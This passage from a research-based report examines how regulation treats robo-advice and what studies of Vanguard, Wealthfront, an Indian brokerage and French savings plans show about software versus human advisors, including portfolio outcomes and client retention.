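The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. It said in *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) that it did not intend to issue final rules and would need a new proposal for any future action in the area. Registered advisers still owe their clients a duty of loyalty, so the withdrawal didn't make such conduct legal. But firms can often meet that duty by disclosing a conflict instead of removing it, and few clients will read a disclosure about how a chatbot chooses its words.

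For registered advisers in the US, then, fiduciary duty covers advice from a language model like any other advice. The 2024 exemption also seems broad enough for conversational AI. It covers advice generated by "software-based models, algorithms, or applications", and the SEC added the words "similar digital platform" to allow for technologies that didn't exist yet. If so, the nurse could tell a small firm's chatbot about the house and the chatbot could advise her to keep the deposit in cash, but the firm's employees could not give her that advice.

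The EU and the UK have also relied mainly on their existing rules for advice. ESMA said in 2024 that a firm's management body remains responsible for its decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for uses it classifies as high-risk, which include credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance but not investment advice. The FCA said in 2025 that it didn't plan new rules specifically for AI, because its existing rules on consumer protection and senior managers already applied. These duties concern firms authorised to give advice, and may not cover a general-purpose chatbot at all if its owner isn't an authorised adviser.

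### Whether the law protected human advisors

The law may have preserved human jobs indirectly. Firms face large penalties when their software goes wrong, and unclear legal duties might have made them cautious about relying on it. A general counsel might reasonably want a qualified person to handle a case such as an inherited farm.

The firms that paid penalties provide little support for this. Three years after its settlement, Schwab chose to keep its software and drop the human advisors. Wealthfront still had no human advisors when it listed its shares, seven years after its fine. Betterment had human advisors before its penalty and has them now, but the changes the SEC described were to disclosures, procedures and how engineers and compliance staff worked together. Other factors, especially cost, also affected these decisions, so these cases can't rule out a small effect.

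Licensing may even have favoured software. People who give individual investment advice in the US generally have to pass an exam and register. Betterment's unlicensed support staff can't tell a client what to invest in, although its software can recommend a portfolio to the same client. A firm has to train and license each additional advisor, but only has to register and supervise its software's advice once.

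Regulators appear to have allowed advice without human contact and required people mainly in compliance and in the design and testing of algorithms. This fits the task models' prediction that automation would create supervisory work, and the law gave firms a reason to do that work even when clients couldn't see it. It also fits part of the credence-goods account, because someone always had to answer for the advice, although the responsible party was nearly always a company rather than an individual.

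Regulators could have required a qualified person to approve each portfolio. Our imaginary firm would then have needed 140 reviewers, costing $28 million a year at $200,000 each. That is $28 per client, more than a third of what Wealthfront earns in a year from advising its average client. None of these places had such a rule, so Vanguard and Betterment employed human advisors because they expected clients to want them.

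## What happened to clients' portfolios

Clients may want a human advisor even if one wouldn't improve their investments. Researchers have studied account records from Vanguard's hybrid service, Wealthfront, an Indian brokerage and French workplace savings plans. They mostly compared software with what clients had done by themselves, so the results can show whether software did better than amateurs, but not directly whether it did better than professionals.

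### Less risk for about the same return

Rossi and Utkus followed 55,202 Vanguard customers who managed their own investments before joining the hybrid between 2015 and 2017. Their average age was 64. The table compares their average holdings a month before joining and six months after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 56% | 59% |
| Bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Cash | 19% | 2% |
| Index funds, as a share of fund holdings | 46% | 81% |
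| International funds, as a share of fund holdings | 11% | 31% |
| Annual cost of the funds | 0.23% | 0.10% |

To judge whether the new portfolios were better, Rossi and Utkus used the Sharpe ratio, which compares a portfolio's return with its volatility, or how much its value tends to fluctuate:

Sharpe ratio = (expected return − return on cash) / volatility

Suppose the nurse's portfolio is expected to beat cash by 4% a year and has a volatility of 10%, so its Sharpe ratio is 0.4. A colleague's portfolio is expected to beat cash by 5%, but its volatility is 20%, so its ratio is only 0.25. If the nurse finds her portfolio too risky, she can move half of her money into cash. Her extra return and her volatility both halve, so the ratio stays at 0.4. The ratio therefore measures how good a mix of investments is, but not how much risk the client should take.

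The average ratio among Vanguard's clients rose 16.1%, from 0.329 to 0.382. Their expected return above cash fell slightly, from 3.22% to 3.03%, but volatility fell much more, from 9.29% to 7.82%. When Rossi and Utkus compared each client's portfolio with the same client's earlier one, the average gain was smaller, about 10.9%. It was 7.4% when they used US shares as the benchmark instead of global shares.

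These expected returns come from a model. Rossi and Utkus measured how strongly each investment moved with a world share index, which had beaten cash by 5.3% a year on average. If a fund moved half as much as the index, they expected it to beat cash by half of 5.3%. They assumed that any fluctuation unrelated to the index added to a portfolio's risk but not to its expected return. Most financial economists would accept that assumption, but it guarantees that broad index funds look good.

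The calculation also appears to leave out what clients paid. Their fund costs fell by 0.13 percentage points, but a new 0.30% advisory fee raised their total cost from 0.23% to 0.40% a year. For the median client, with $407,652, that was about $690 more a year. The table below subtracts these costs from the average returns and shows how the same portfolio would do at other fees. Its ratios are rough because they use averages across clients rather than each client's own ratio.

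| Portfolio | Advisory fee | Return above cash, after costs | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client's own | None | 2.99% | 9.29% | 0.32 |
| The software's, at the current fee for Vanguard's pure robo-advisor | 0.15% | 2.78% | 7.82% | 0.36 |
| The software's, at the hybrid's fee | 0.30% | 2.63% | 7.82% | 0.34 |
| The software's, at a typical human advisor's fee | 1% | 1.93% | 7.82% | 0.25 |

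On these figures, the hybrid improved the ratio by only about 4% after costs. The improvement would vanish at a fee of about 0.41%, so anyone charging more would have to offer these clients something besides a well-diversified portfolio. Vanguard's customers were hard to help, though, because they already owned cheap funds. Somebody whose funds cost 1% a year would have gained much more.

Clients also saved time. They spent longer on Vanguard's website in the month they joined, but eventually spent about half an hour less there each month than before. Rossi and Utkus value this saving at roughly $450 a year, assuming clients had jobs and earned about $72 an hour. That assumption is doubtful for a group with a median age of 65.

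Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive rather than causal, because clients chose whether and when to join. People were more likely to sign up when markets were volatile and when their own portfolios were doing badly, and the main sample excludes anyone who left within six months. Still, the software changed the portfolios by a fixed method within a month or two, so it is hard to credit the new holdings to anything else. It is less clear how far these clients would have improved their portfolios anyway. (Utkus worked for Vanguard until 2020.)

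### Who gained the most

The weakest portfolios improved most. The Sharpe ratio rose from 0.08 to 0.31 at the fifth percentile, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 at the 95th. Rossi and Utkus used a machine-learning method to test which of 14 characteristics predicted a client's improvement. The proportion of a client's money already in shares accounted for 78% of the method's predictive power, and age for less than 1%. Among clients who had owned no shares, the Sharpe ratio rose by almost 0.3. Some of them may have had good reasons to hold cash, such as hoping to buy a house soon, and the Sharpe ratio doesn't account for such reasons.

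Gains were also uneven in India, where D'Acunto and colleagues studied a brokerage with more than 800,000 retail accounts. In July 2015 the brokerage introduced a portfolio optimiser, which read a client's holdings and suggested better weights. According to the CFA Institute (2019), the optimiser used a constrained version of Markowitz's method and focused on Indian shares. Clients could make all the suggested trades with one click or ignore them.

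| | Clients with few stocks before | Clients already well diversified |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stocks | Rose by more than 80% | No increase |
| Volatility | Fell by more than half | Barely fell |
| Returns | Improved | About the same |
| Fees | About the same | Much higher |

The clients who gained had typically owned fewer than five stocks. Adding a few stocks removes much more risk from a portfolio of two than from a portfolio of thirty. The well-diversified clients used the optimiser too often and paid for the extra trading. Vanguard's hybrid largely avoided this problem because its software determined when to rebalance and its fee didn't depend on the number of trades.

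Even clients whose returns did not improve developed better habits. They became less likely to chase stocks that had just risen, or to sell winners while holding on to losers. To check that the optimiser was responsible, D'Acunto and colleagues compared clients who answered a phone call with clients who missed it. Whether someone answers the phone is partly chance, so this is better evidence of cause than comparing people who chose the tool with people who did not.

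### Savers with less money

Firms have little reason to serve many of the people who could gain most from software. On July 7, 2015, Wealthfront cut its minimum balance from $5,000 to $500. Reher and Sokolinski (2024), in *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, used the company's records to see who joined as a result. They focused on households in the second and third fifths of the US wealth distribution, with roughly $1,000 to $42,000 in cash and investments. These households made up about 31% of clients who joined after the cut, compared with about 15% of those who had joined before it.

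The old minimum had clearly held people back. More than half of the earlier clients in this group had started with exactly $5,000, and the bunching disappeared as soon as the minimum fell. Of the new clients, 71% deposited more money later, which suggests they weren't merely trying the service out. By the end of February 2016, 98% still had their accounts, although US shares had twice fallen by more than 10% since the minimum fell. That is encouraging for a service without human advisors, but clients could have withdrawn most of their money without closing their accounts.

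The poorest fifth of households, with less than $1,000, did not join in greater numbers. Even the new minimum would have taken at least half of their savings.

Wealthfront could hardly have offered these new clients a human advisor, because it then charged no advisory fee on accounts below $10,000.

Reher and Sokolinski also compared 1,913 self-managed portfolios with the ones Wealthfront would have given the same people. Wealthfront's portfolios were better diversified, and their expected return was about two percentage points higher. They put these differences into a model of lifetime saving and spending. In the model, new clients gained as much as if they could spend 0.8% more throughout their lives, or $320 a year for someone who spends $40,000. Clients over 55 gained 1.7% and those under 35 gained 0.6%, mainly because many younger people would soon have saved $5,000 anyway. Without the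 better diversification, the gain would have been 70% smaller.

The model could reproduce the rise in sign-ups from the quality of the portfolios alone, without assuming that clients would pay for peace of mind. This is some evidence against *Money Doctors* as an explanation of why people joined Wealthfront. But people who wanted a human advisor they could trust would probably have avoided a firm that didn't offer one.

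People who choose a robo-advisor may differ from those who don't. Reuter (2022) raised this problem with an earlier draft of Reher and Sokolinski's paper in *Discussion of "Automation and Inequality in Wealth Management"*. Reher and Sokolinski accept that the clients they studied were probably more sophisticated than the average American. They argue that less sophisticated people would gain more from the service but be less likely to sign up.

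In August 2017, the French asset manager Amundi brought a robo-advisor to small savers by adding it to workplace savings plans, in which employees divide part of their pay among a set of funds. The software recommends a portfolio, and the saver decides whether to accept it. Bianchi and Brière (2026), in *Can Robot-Advising Reduce Inequalities?*, estimate that the robo-advisor cut the gap in returns between richer and poorer savers by 37%, and between older and younger ones by 74%.

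The service also opened a gap between men's and women's returns. Women had earned about the same as men, or slightly more, but after the service arrived men earned 0.48 percentage points more a year. The algorithm did not use the saver's sex. But women reported less tolerance for risk, so it recommended fewer shares to them, and they were also less likely to sign up when it proposed an increase in shares. Shares did well over most of the period, which favoured investors who held more of them. In a long downturn, women's more cautious portfolios might have done better.

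### Advice that clients may ignore

The French service shows what happens when software gives advice but the client keeps control. In *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, Bianchi and Brière (2024) studied 14,635 people who had signed up by November 2018 and held 18,164 accounts between them. They compared these subscribers with a sample of people who had started to sign up and then declined, using records from January 2016 to June 2021. Brière works for Amundi.

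If a client accepted the first recommendation, the software carried it out. Later, when her portfolio drifted too far from its target, she got an email alert. The trades went through only if she logged in and approved them.

Subscribers paid more attention to their savings. They logged in 0.28 more times a month, compared with an average of about one, and spent nearly four more minutes on the website, compared with an average of about six. Vanguard's clients, whose software traded without needing their approval, eventually spent less time on their savings. An alert that requires a response makes people look at their accounts, though this is useful only if it leads to better decisions or teaches them something.

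Subscribers' annual returns rose by about 2.6 percentage points relative to those of people who had declined the service. Their holdings in shares rose by three points from an average of 22%, but this explains only a small part of the increase in returns. To isolate the effect of rebalancing, Bianchi and Brière compared subscribers with 1,295 people who had declined the service but already held almost the portfolio it recommended. Subscribers still did better by about 1.2 points a year. That is a large benefit from rebalancing portfolios with so little in shares, and it may not recur in other markets. The researchers urge caution because they had only a few years of returns.

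When markets fell in late 2018 and early 2020, clients rebalanced after only 22.5% of the software's alerts, compared with 48% in ordinary months. Those who did rebalance still usually made the trades that the software suggested. Rebalancing after a fall means buying more shares just after losing money on them. For example, a saver with €10,000 and a target of 25% in shares loses €625 if the shares fall by a quarter. She then has €1,875 in shares and €7,500 in everything else, and has to buy about €470 of shares to get back to 25%.

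Keeping control over rebalancing cost the average client very little. Bianchi and Brière compared clients' actual returns with what they would have earned if the software had rebalanced automatically after every alert. They report the difference as 0.025% a year in one place and 0.054% in another, or between €9 and €19 on the average balance of €34,811. But results varied widely. About one client in twenty earned at least 2.9% a year less than they would have with automatic rebalancing, and about one in twenty earned at least 1.3% more.

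In *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), a Toulouse School of Economics interview about the study, the researchers argue for keeping investors involved, partly because they may learn from it. They also warn that the benefits may be fragile when markets fall. Both falls in their data were short. A client who ignores the alert and doesn't buy after a fall loses out if the market recovers quickly, but loses less if the decline is long. Their records also end before 2022, when bonds and shares fell together and rebalancing into either would have felt unsafe.

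The services differed in how much they asked of the client:

| Service | What the client must do | What clients did |
|---|---|---|
| Free advice to German households | Place the trades | Very few followed the advice |
| Indian optimiser | Open the tool and click | Some gained, while others traded too much |
| French savings plans | Log in and approve after an alert | Rebalanced after 48% of alerts, but 22.5% in market falls |
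| Vanguard's hybrid and Wealthfront | Nothing, once she has joined | Software rebalanced for them |

The German result comes from a 2012 study by Bhattacharya and colleagues, which Rossi and Utkus cite as evidence that advice needs automatic execution to work. The French figures suggest that this overstates the case, because savers who had to approve every change still did nearly as well as they would have with automatic trading. But automatic trading matters more for the minority who would otherwise ignore alerts at the wrong time. If a nervous client does nothing, her portfolio drifts from its target in the French service, while Wealthfront moves it back. This agrees with what Lambrecht and colleagues found with experimental money, although neither design stops a client from selling everything.

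### Human advisors' own mistakes

The evidence on professional advisors is unfavorable, though a good one could still do better than software that beats amateurs. Rossi and Utkus cite a 2018 study of the Canadian market by Linnainmaa and colleagues, which found that clients with advisors took more risk, as *Money Doctors* predicts, but didn't earn enough from the extra risk to cover the cost of the advice.

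The advisors may have believed in what they recommended. Research by Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) suggests that advisors have biases of their own, and Reher and Sokolinski cite it as evidence that advisors make impulsive recommendations. Fiduciary duty does little to prevent this, because an advisor can act in good faith and still be wrong. Reher and Sokolinski also list studies in which advisors pandered to their clients' mistakes or recommended worse products because of commissions.

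Bianchi and Brière cite Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) to support the view that inexperienced investors are less able to detect outright misconduct by advisors. This weakens the case for giving these investors a human advisor to protect them, since they may be the least able to tell a good advisor from a bad one.

Automation removes individual advisors' mistakes from portfolios but not the firm's, as the SEC's cases against Schwab and Betterment showed. It also makes the portfolios of a firm's clients more alike. The middle 80% of clients had between 25% and 100% in shares before they joined Vanguard's hybrid service, and between 40% and 85% afterwards. This protects clients from extreme choices, but if the firm's assumptions are wrong, more of them will be harmed at the same time.

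### Whether the portfolio needed a human

Clients did not each need a human advisor to choose and maintain an ordinary portfolio of index funds, though people still had to design and check the software. Wealthfront is the clearest case, because its clients had no human advisor and their portfolios were still better than the ones people had built themselves. The French savers also took more risk without a person to encourage them.

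Vanguard's hybrid is harder to interpret because every client had access to both software and people. Before a client joined, an advisor explained the plan and could adjust it in response to the client's comments, within what *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020) calls "standardized guardrails". The software then traded automatically, though clients could still ask their advisors to change positions. The data do not show these requests, but the paper reports that, anecdotally, clients seldom made them. This evidence is thin, but the portfolios would probably not have become so similar if advisors had often overruled the software.

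Advisors may still have helped by persuading clients to join, or by talking them out of leaving when the market fell. These studies can't separate that help from the effect of the software. The best hint comes from India, where D'Acunto and colleagues reported early results on phone calls between clients and the brokerage's human advisors. Clients' demand for human advice rose after they adopted the optimiser. The optimiser left every decision to the client, so some of them may have wanted a second opinion.

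## What human advisors add when the portfolio is automated

Between 2014 and 2018, Vanguard's hybrid service used software to manage every portfolio, and its scheduling system assigned each new client an advisor more or less at random. Clients therefore had roughly the same portfolio management but different advisors. In *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025) used the service's records to measure the advisors' contribution separately from the software's.

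The paper revises the group's 2023 study of algorithm aversion and omits the firm's name, which the 2023 draft included. Fiona Greig, a co-author, works at Vanguard, and another co-author, Stephen Utkus, used to. A third, Alberto Rossi, says on his website that the *Journal of Finance* has invited them to revise and resubmit the paper.

Advisors in this service explained the software's plan, answered questions, reassured clients, and helped them plan for matters such as tax and debt, while the software handled the investing.

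### How clients got their advisors

A new client first told the service her age, income, wealth, investment horizon and preferences, and the software produced a plan and a portfolio. To finish signing up, she had to talk to an advisor. The system assigned her one who was free when she was and had room for more clients, without trying to match nervous clients with reassuring advisors. According to Rossi (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion and Robo-Advisors*, all advisors had the same target number of clients, and managers controlled how quickly each one took on new clients.

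Greig and colleagues had no direct measure of an advisor's skill, so they used retention, the share of clients who stayed. But a client who leaves lowers her own advisor's score, which then seems to predict that she would leave. They therefore calculated the score for each client from the advisor's other clients. If an advisor has 200 clients and 180 stay, the score is 180 out of 199, or 90.5%, for a client who left, and 179 out of 199, or 89.9%, for a client who stayed. This way, a client's own decision doesn't create a false link between a low score and leaving.

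They then divided the advisors at the median for client retention. Here, "good" and "weaker" refer only to whether an advisor was above or below that median.

The two groups of clients looked similar before they joined. Those who got good advisors were 64.5 years old on average and 58% were men, compared with 65.7 years and 62% for the others. They had about $947,000 at Vanguard, compared with $994,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The age difference was small but too large to be due to chance alone, perhaps because people who were free at different times of day met different advisors. But the results hardly changed when Greig and colleagues adjusted for age and the other characteristics they could observe.

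The paper also found little evidence that weaker advisors lost more clients because they were better at selling. An advisor who talked doubtful people into joining would lose more of them later, but should also have signed up more people, and weaker advisors didn't. Those with the fewest clients signed up somewhat fewer, but leaving them out made no real difference to the results.

According to Rossi, Vanguard already required $500,000 for a dedicated advisor. The comparison covers 49,824 people, and more than half of the service's clients had less than $500,000 in it a year after joining. Many of them probably dealt with the shared pool of advisors, which would make the difference between the two groups less clear. The study counted each client under their first advisor, and the results were almost the same for clients who only ever dealt with one.

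### Whether advisors changed the portfolios

Greig and colleagues found no sign that good advisors obtained better portfolios for their clients, a difference that could have explained why clients stayed. The service had five standard paths for adjusting the mix of shares and bonds over time, and about 96% of clients followed two of them. A client's age and market movements together explained more than 71% of the differences in monthly returns, and adding the advisor's identity explained practically nothing more.

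By contrast, the Canadian advisors in the study by Foerster and colleagues strongly influenced how much risk their clients took. Vanguard's software removed that influence, so the Vanguard study can't test the prediction in *Money Doctors* that a trusted advisor leads clients to take more risk. In the Vanguard study, trust could affect only whether clients stayed.

### Who stayed

After one year, 96.2% of clients with good advisors were still in the service, compared with 95.5% of those with weaker ones. After three years the figures were 90.6% and 86.8%, a difference of 38 clients per 1,000. At any given time, clients with good advisors were about 25% less likely to leave.

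The gap was larger after losses. The table gives the share of clients who left in a month, calculated from the paper's estimates.

| Client's returns | Good advisor | Weaker advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Positive on average since joining | 0.34% | 0.44% |
| Negative on average since joining | 0.43% | 0.62% |
| Positive in the previous month | 0.35% | 0.45% |
| Negative in the previous month | 0.35% | 0.58% |

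A single bad month had no visible effect on how many clients with good advisors left, but it raised the number leaving among clients with weaker advisors by nearly a third. When clients had lost money on average since joining, both groups left more often, so even good advisors did not fully offset the effect of a longer run of losses.

These numbers are small. In the month after a loss, more than 99% of clients stayed with either kind of advisor. Most clients evidently didn't need an especially good advisor to get through a bad month, which fits Lambrecht and colleagues' results for automatic investing. Markets were also fairly calm from 2014 to 2018. Clients lost money so seldom that Greig and colleagues could follow those with good and bad returns separately for only 15 months before the estimates became unreliable. We don't know how the two kinds of advisor would have compared in a crash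 like that of 2008.

### Contact before and after a fall

Vanguard logged every meeting between clients and advisors, including who scheduled it. Clients with good advisors spent 133 minutes a year with them, and clients with weaker advisors spent 115. The extra 18 minutes came from meetings the advisors scheduled. Clients in both groups asked for about the same amount of time themselves.

The extra meetings also went beyond the regular check-ins the firm required. Weaker advisors apparently did what the firm asked, while good advisors called clients more often when nothing was wrong.

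In bad markets the pattern reversed, and clients with weaker advisors had more contact than the others. Greig and colleagues think this contact came too late. Explaining to a client beforehand why her portfolio will sometimes fall gives her less reason to panic when it does. If she first hears the explanation after losing money, she may take it for an excuse.

That is plausible, but the system only randomized which advisor each client got, not how often they met. Good advisors may also have explained things more clearly or been more likeable, and their extra calls may have mattered less than what they said. Some clients who had already decided to leave may have stopped accepting meetings, which would lower the weaker advisors' average number of meetings. A firm could test the effect of timing by telling randomly chosen advisors to call clients in quiet months and checking whether fewer of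 those clients left after the next market fall.

The website records partly support the idea that good advisors explained more. Clients with weaker advisors spent 467 minutes a year on the website, compared with 401 for clients with good advisors, although both groups used the app about equally. Clients with good advisors spent about 48 fewer minutes a year on their investments in meetings and on the website combined, perhaps because they had fewer unanswered questions.

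Clients generally logged in less when markets fell. At those times, clients with weaker advisors logged in more than other clients, perhaps to find out what the software was doing with their money.

### Why clients left

Vanguard had exit interviews for more than 95% of the clients who left. Excluding deaths, clients gave 43 different reasons for leaving. The most common was wanting to manage their own money, at 29%. Another 8% had moved their money away from Vanguard, and 6% disagreed with the investment philosophy.

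Clients who left weaker advisors were more likely to say that they wanted to manage their own money or disagreed with the method. Those who left good advisors more often mentioned the cost or the returns. Good advisors may have persuaded clients that the method made sense, but they could not change the fee. Consistent with their answers, clients who left weaker advisors were 50% more likely to keep an account at Vanguard and run it themselves, so they seem to have rejected the service rather than the company.

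Answers worded like "Client is unhappy with portfolio returns" suggest that an employee wrote them down. If that employee was the client's own advisor, the client may have been too polite to complain about them, or the advisor may have preferred to record a different reason. The type of account the client chose next is therefore better evidence than the stated reason.

### A model of staying or leaving

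To put a value on all this, Greig and colleagues built a new version of their model in which a client decides each month whether to stay in the service or invest by herself. Her decision depends on how much more she expects to earn with the service than alone, and on any other benefit or annoyance of being a client, such as peace of mind, tax advice, or dislike of dealing with an algorithm. Greig and colleagues call this second factor flow utility and measure it in the same units as returns.

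As in the 2023 version, she corrects her initial belief about the service as returns come in. If that belief is as firm as it would be after n years of data, then after one more year

new belief = old belief + (this year's result − old belief) / (n + 1)

The greater n is, the less one year can change a client's mind. Estimated from how strongly clients reacted to bad returns, n was about 20 years for those with a good advisor and 12 for those with a weaker one. These clients had only just joined, so the figures measure their confidence rather than how much evidence they had seen.

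Suppose the result is 20 percentage points below what a client expected. In the model, every client starts out believing that the service will beat her own investing by about 2.5% a year. The last two rows use a simplified version of the model from the paper's appendix.

| | Good advisor | Weaker advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence at the start | 20 years of returns | 12 years of returns |
| Fall in her belief | 20/21, or 0.95 points | 20/13, or 1.54 points |
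| Advantage she now expects | 1.6% a year | 1.0% a year |
| Chance of leaving next month, before | 0.35% | 0.44% |
| Chance of leaving next month, after | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Both clients still expect the service to do better than they would, so if the model considered only expected performance, neither would leave. Some such clients do leave because the model adds random reasons for leaving, such as a sudden need for money, which more often outweigh the benefit of staying when the service seems less valuable. A year this bad is also far outside the data, since the model's volatility, taken from clients' actual returns, is less than 5% a year.

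In the model, oddly, the alternative to the service earns a fixed return, so a fall in the whole market counts as evidence against the algorithm. In reality, the client's own shares would have fallen too. This makes advisors' explanations more important, because an advisor who points this out gives the client accurate information and a good reason to lose less confidence in the algorithm.

Investors also don't seem to revise their plans as neatly as the model assumes. In Rational Reminder's *Investor Beliefs and Financial Advice*, Utkus discussed surveys of Vanguard investors, most of whom ran their own accounts. When investors expected stocks to return one percentage point more, they raised the share of their money in stocks by only 0.7 points, whereas a standard model would predict at least five. Fear of a disaster influenced them much more. A good advisor may mainly address that fear,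 which the model doesn't separate from the client's doubts about the average return.

### What a good advisor is worth

According to the estimates, a good advisor gives a client additional utility worth 0.3% of her money each year, which happens to equal the service's fee. Over her lifetime, moving from a weaker advisor to a good one would be worth as much to her as a single payment of 9.6% of her initial wealth.

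Confidence accounts for surprisingly little of the value a good advisor adds. If a weaker advisor made clients as confident as a good one does but changed nothing else, those clients would gain only about 0.4% of their wealth, compared with nearly 9% if the advisor instead matched the good one's flow utility (the benefit clients get in each period).

The firm gains too, because clients who stay keep paying fees. The paper's text puts this gain at 26 basis points of the client's money, but its table shows the value of future fees rising from 1.95% to 2.11% of that money, a gain of 16 basis points. One sentence in the paper gives both figures, but 16 fits the calculation. For a client with the average balance of $758,378, it comes to about $1,200 in total over the time she stays.

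That could easily pay for the additional contact. At an illustrative $111 an hour, 18 extra minutes a year cost about $33, or $310 over the roughly nine years the average client would stay. If the extra time is what keeps the client, it would earn the firm more than it costs for anyone with more than roughly $190,000. For a client with $50,000, the firm would spend the same $310 to gain $80.

#### Where the 9.6% comes from

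The paper's figures make it possible to take the client's gain apart. In the model, the value of the service is the benefit per month times the expected number of months:

weaker advisor: 0.606% × 100 months = 60.7%

good advisor: 0.631% × 111 months = 69.8%

The difference of about nine points corresponds to the 9.6%. Only about a quarter of it comes from each month being better with a good advisor. The rest comes from the client staying about 11 months longer, with each extra month worth 0.63% of her wealth under the model's assumptions.

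This is a very generous assumption. Even with a weaker advisor, flow utility accounts for about 0.4% a month, or 4.75% a year. For the average client that is $36,000 a year, on top of any improvement in her returns, from a service that costs her $2,275. Few people would value a couple of hours of conversation and some tax advice that highly.

The model can explain why so few clients leave only if the benefit is this large. It doesn't account for inertia, although people often keep a service because they never get around to cancelling it. If inertia explains much of why clients stay, both an additional month and a good advisor are worth less to them than the model implies.

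The rest of the monthly benefit comes from the assumed 2.5% advantage in annual returns. Greig and colleagues based this figure on the difference in returns between advised clients and people who managed their own money, some of whom held only cash in certain months. Shares did well in this period, so part of the difference may reflect how much risk people took. Rossi and Utkus, by contrast, found that clients' expected returns fell slightly when they joined the same service.

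The estimates are also imprecise. Within one standard error, the confidence that a good advisor creates is equivalent to 14 to 30 years of data, compared with 10 to 14 years for a weaker one. The difference in flow utility is only about 1.25 times its standard error if the errors for the two kinds of advisor are independent, which they may not be. The finding that good advisors keep more clients is much more secure because it doesn't depend on the model.

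### Information or persuasion

An advisor might keep a client by telling her something true about the service, making her feel looked after, or talking her into expecting too much. These would be very different services to the client.

Greig and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't distinguish confidence based on evidence from confidence based on an advisor's persuasive manner. They also assume that both kinds of advisor leave clients with the same expected return. If good advisors actually made their clients more optimistic, the model would count much of that optimism as flow utility. In principle, returns would correct clients' expectations over time and reveal the difference. But the model was fitted to only 15 months of data. If a client's initial belief had as much weight as 12 years of data, it would still make up about 90% of their expectation after those 15 months.

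The 30 basis points could reflect warmth, useful help, or a sales pitch. The firm earns more when clients stay for any of these reasons, so paying advisors for retention would reward all three equally. A client who can't judge the quality of advice would have trouble telling them apart.

### Whether experienced clients need less reassurance

The 2023 draft found signs that clients need less reassurance as they gain experience. A falling market had a strong effect on whether newer clients left but no clear effect on more experienced ones. The 2025 version, which uses the returns on each client's own portfolio, gives a different picture:

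| Time in the service | Advisor | Left in the month after a gain | Left in the month after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the median | Good | 0.33% | 0.37% |
| Below the median | Weaker | 0.42% | 0.58% |
| Above the median | Good | 0.36% | 0.31% |
| Above the median | Weaker | 0.47% | 0.61% |

Experienced clients with weaker advisors reacted to losses almost as much as newer clients did. After a loss, having a good advisor helped experienced clients more, if anything, than newer ones, but the difference was within the margin of error. The paper's table therefore gives little support to the claim in its introduction that the advisor's effect is stronger for newer clients, or to the claim repeated in its conclusion that experienced clients react less to turbulence.

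Two other conclusions changed. In 2023, the researchers estimated that a good advisor removed about 90% of the variance in a client's beliefs about the service, relative to a weaker advisor. The new estimates imply about 40%. The earlier draft also presented the whole result as algorithm aversion, but estimated flow utility is now positive even for clients with weaker advisors, which suggests that, on balance, they liked the service or at least didn't mind it.

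The need for a good advisor did not visibly fade over the three years that the data cover. This counts against the idea that human advisors merely introduce people to the software and then become unnecessary, though the need might still fade over ten years.

### Compared with no advisor at all

Everyone in the study had a human advisor, so the results show what a good advisor adds compared with a weaker one. Removing advisors altogether could have a larger effect if weaker advisors still calmed many clients who would otherwise have left. The effect could also be smaller if some weaker advisors made matters worse with a nervous phone call, since their clients would have done as well with an app.

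In 2023, Greig and colleagues treated clients with weaker advisors as similar to clients who had only an algorithm. The new version of their paper drops this comparison. Wealthfront, which has no human advisors, provides a rough check. It has lost about 5% of its clients a year, compared with 5.7% for Vanguard clients with weaker advisors and 4.2% for those with good ones. But Wealthfront defines a lost client narrowly, which makes its rate look lower, and its clients are much younger, so the comparison is inconclusive. The study also had no AI that could call clients in a quiet month and explain what a market fall would look like.

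Vanguard's clients were also unusual. On average, they were 64 years old, had been with the company for more than 13 years, and had $758,378 in the service (the median was $478,929). All had agreed to talk to an advisor and pay for one. A 30-year-old who chose an app to avoid such conversations might not stay longer if an advisor called her more often.

Staying with an advisor may not have been good for them either. A client who sells everything after a market fall and holds cash for years would have been better off staying, but one who keeps the same index funds and manages them herself saves the fee. People who left weaker advisors were especially likely to manage their own money at Vanguard afterward. Many of those who left kept their accounts, but the study doesn't report whether they sold their shares. Clients may also value things that returns don't capture. In a survey for Vanguard's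 *The emotional and time value of advice* (2025), 86% of advised clients said they had greater peace of mind, though Vanguard sells the advice.

In PKU Financial Review's *The Battle for Trust in Robo-Advisory* (2026), Rossi described the advisor's role as building trust and providing "emotional coaching", while algorithms take over work such as compliance and portfolio construction. He expects advisors who once served 200 to 400 clients to serve many more as a result. Whether clients benefit may depend on how firms use the time that automation frees. At 133 minutes per client, an advisor with 400 clients already spends almost 900 hours a year in conversation, and one with 1,000 would need more than 2,200. Calls in quiet months would be the easiest to cut, because no client had asked for them.

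## What clients say and choose in surveys and experiments

Vanguard's records show that clients stayed longer with some advisors than with others, but not what those clients thought they were paying for. Researchers have surveyed investors and run experiments to see whose advice people follow. The survey answers need some caution, because a client can say she wants a human advisor without having to pay for one.

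### Why people hired advisors

*The Needs and Wants in Financial Advice* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020), a survey-based study, found that people hire financial advisors largely for peace of mind, an expert's opinion, and someone to take decisions off their hands, rather than for higher returns. Most did not know how much they paid. Vanguard also reported in 2020 that most advised investors knew how they paid for advice, but fewer than half knew how much. Advisors usually take their fee out of the account, so a client with $500,000 may never see a bill for the $5,000 she pays each year. Clients who say their advisor is worth the money may therefore not know what they pay.

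In a study for Vanguard, *Quantifying the investor's view on the value of human and robo-advice*, Costa and Henshaw (2022) tried to measure investors' peace of mind. In July 2021 a research firm surveyed 1,518 Americans who had at least $100,000 to invest and already used an advisor, a robo-advisor or both, without telling them that Vanguard was paying. Respondents rated their peace of mind from 0 to 10, then guessed what it would be if they managed their investments alone. Costa and Henshaw counted how many scores were 8 or more.

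| | Human-advised | Robo-advised |
|---|---|---|
| Have peace of mind now | 80% | 71% |
| Think they would have it on their own | 24% | 59% |
| Difference | 56 points | 12 points |
| Think they have the ability to invest on their own | 28% | 65% |

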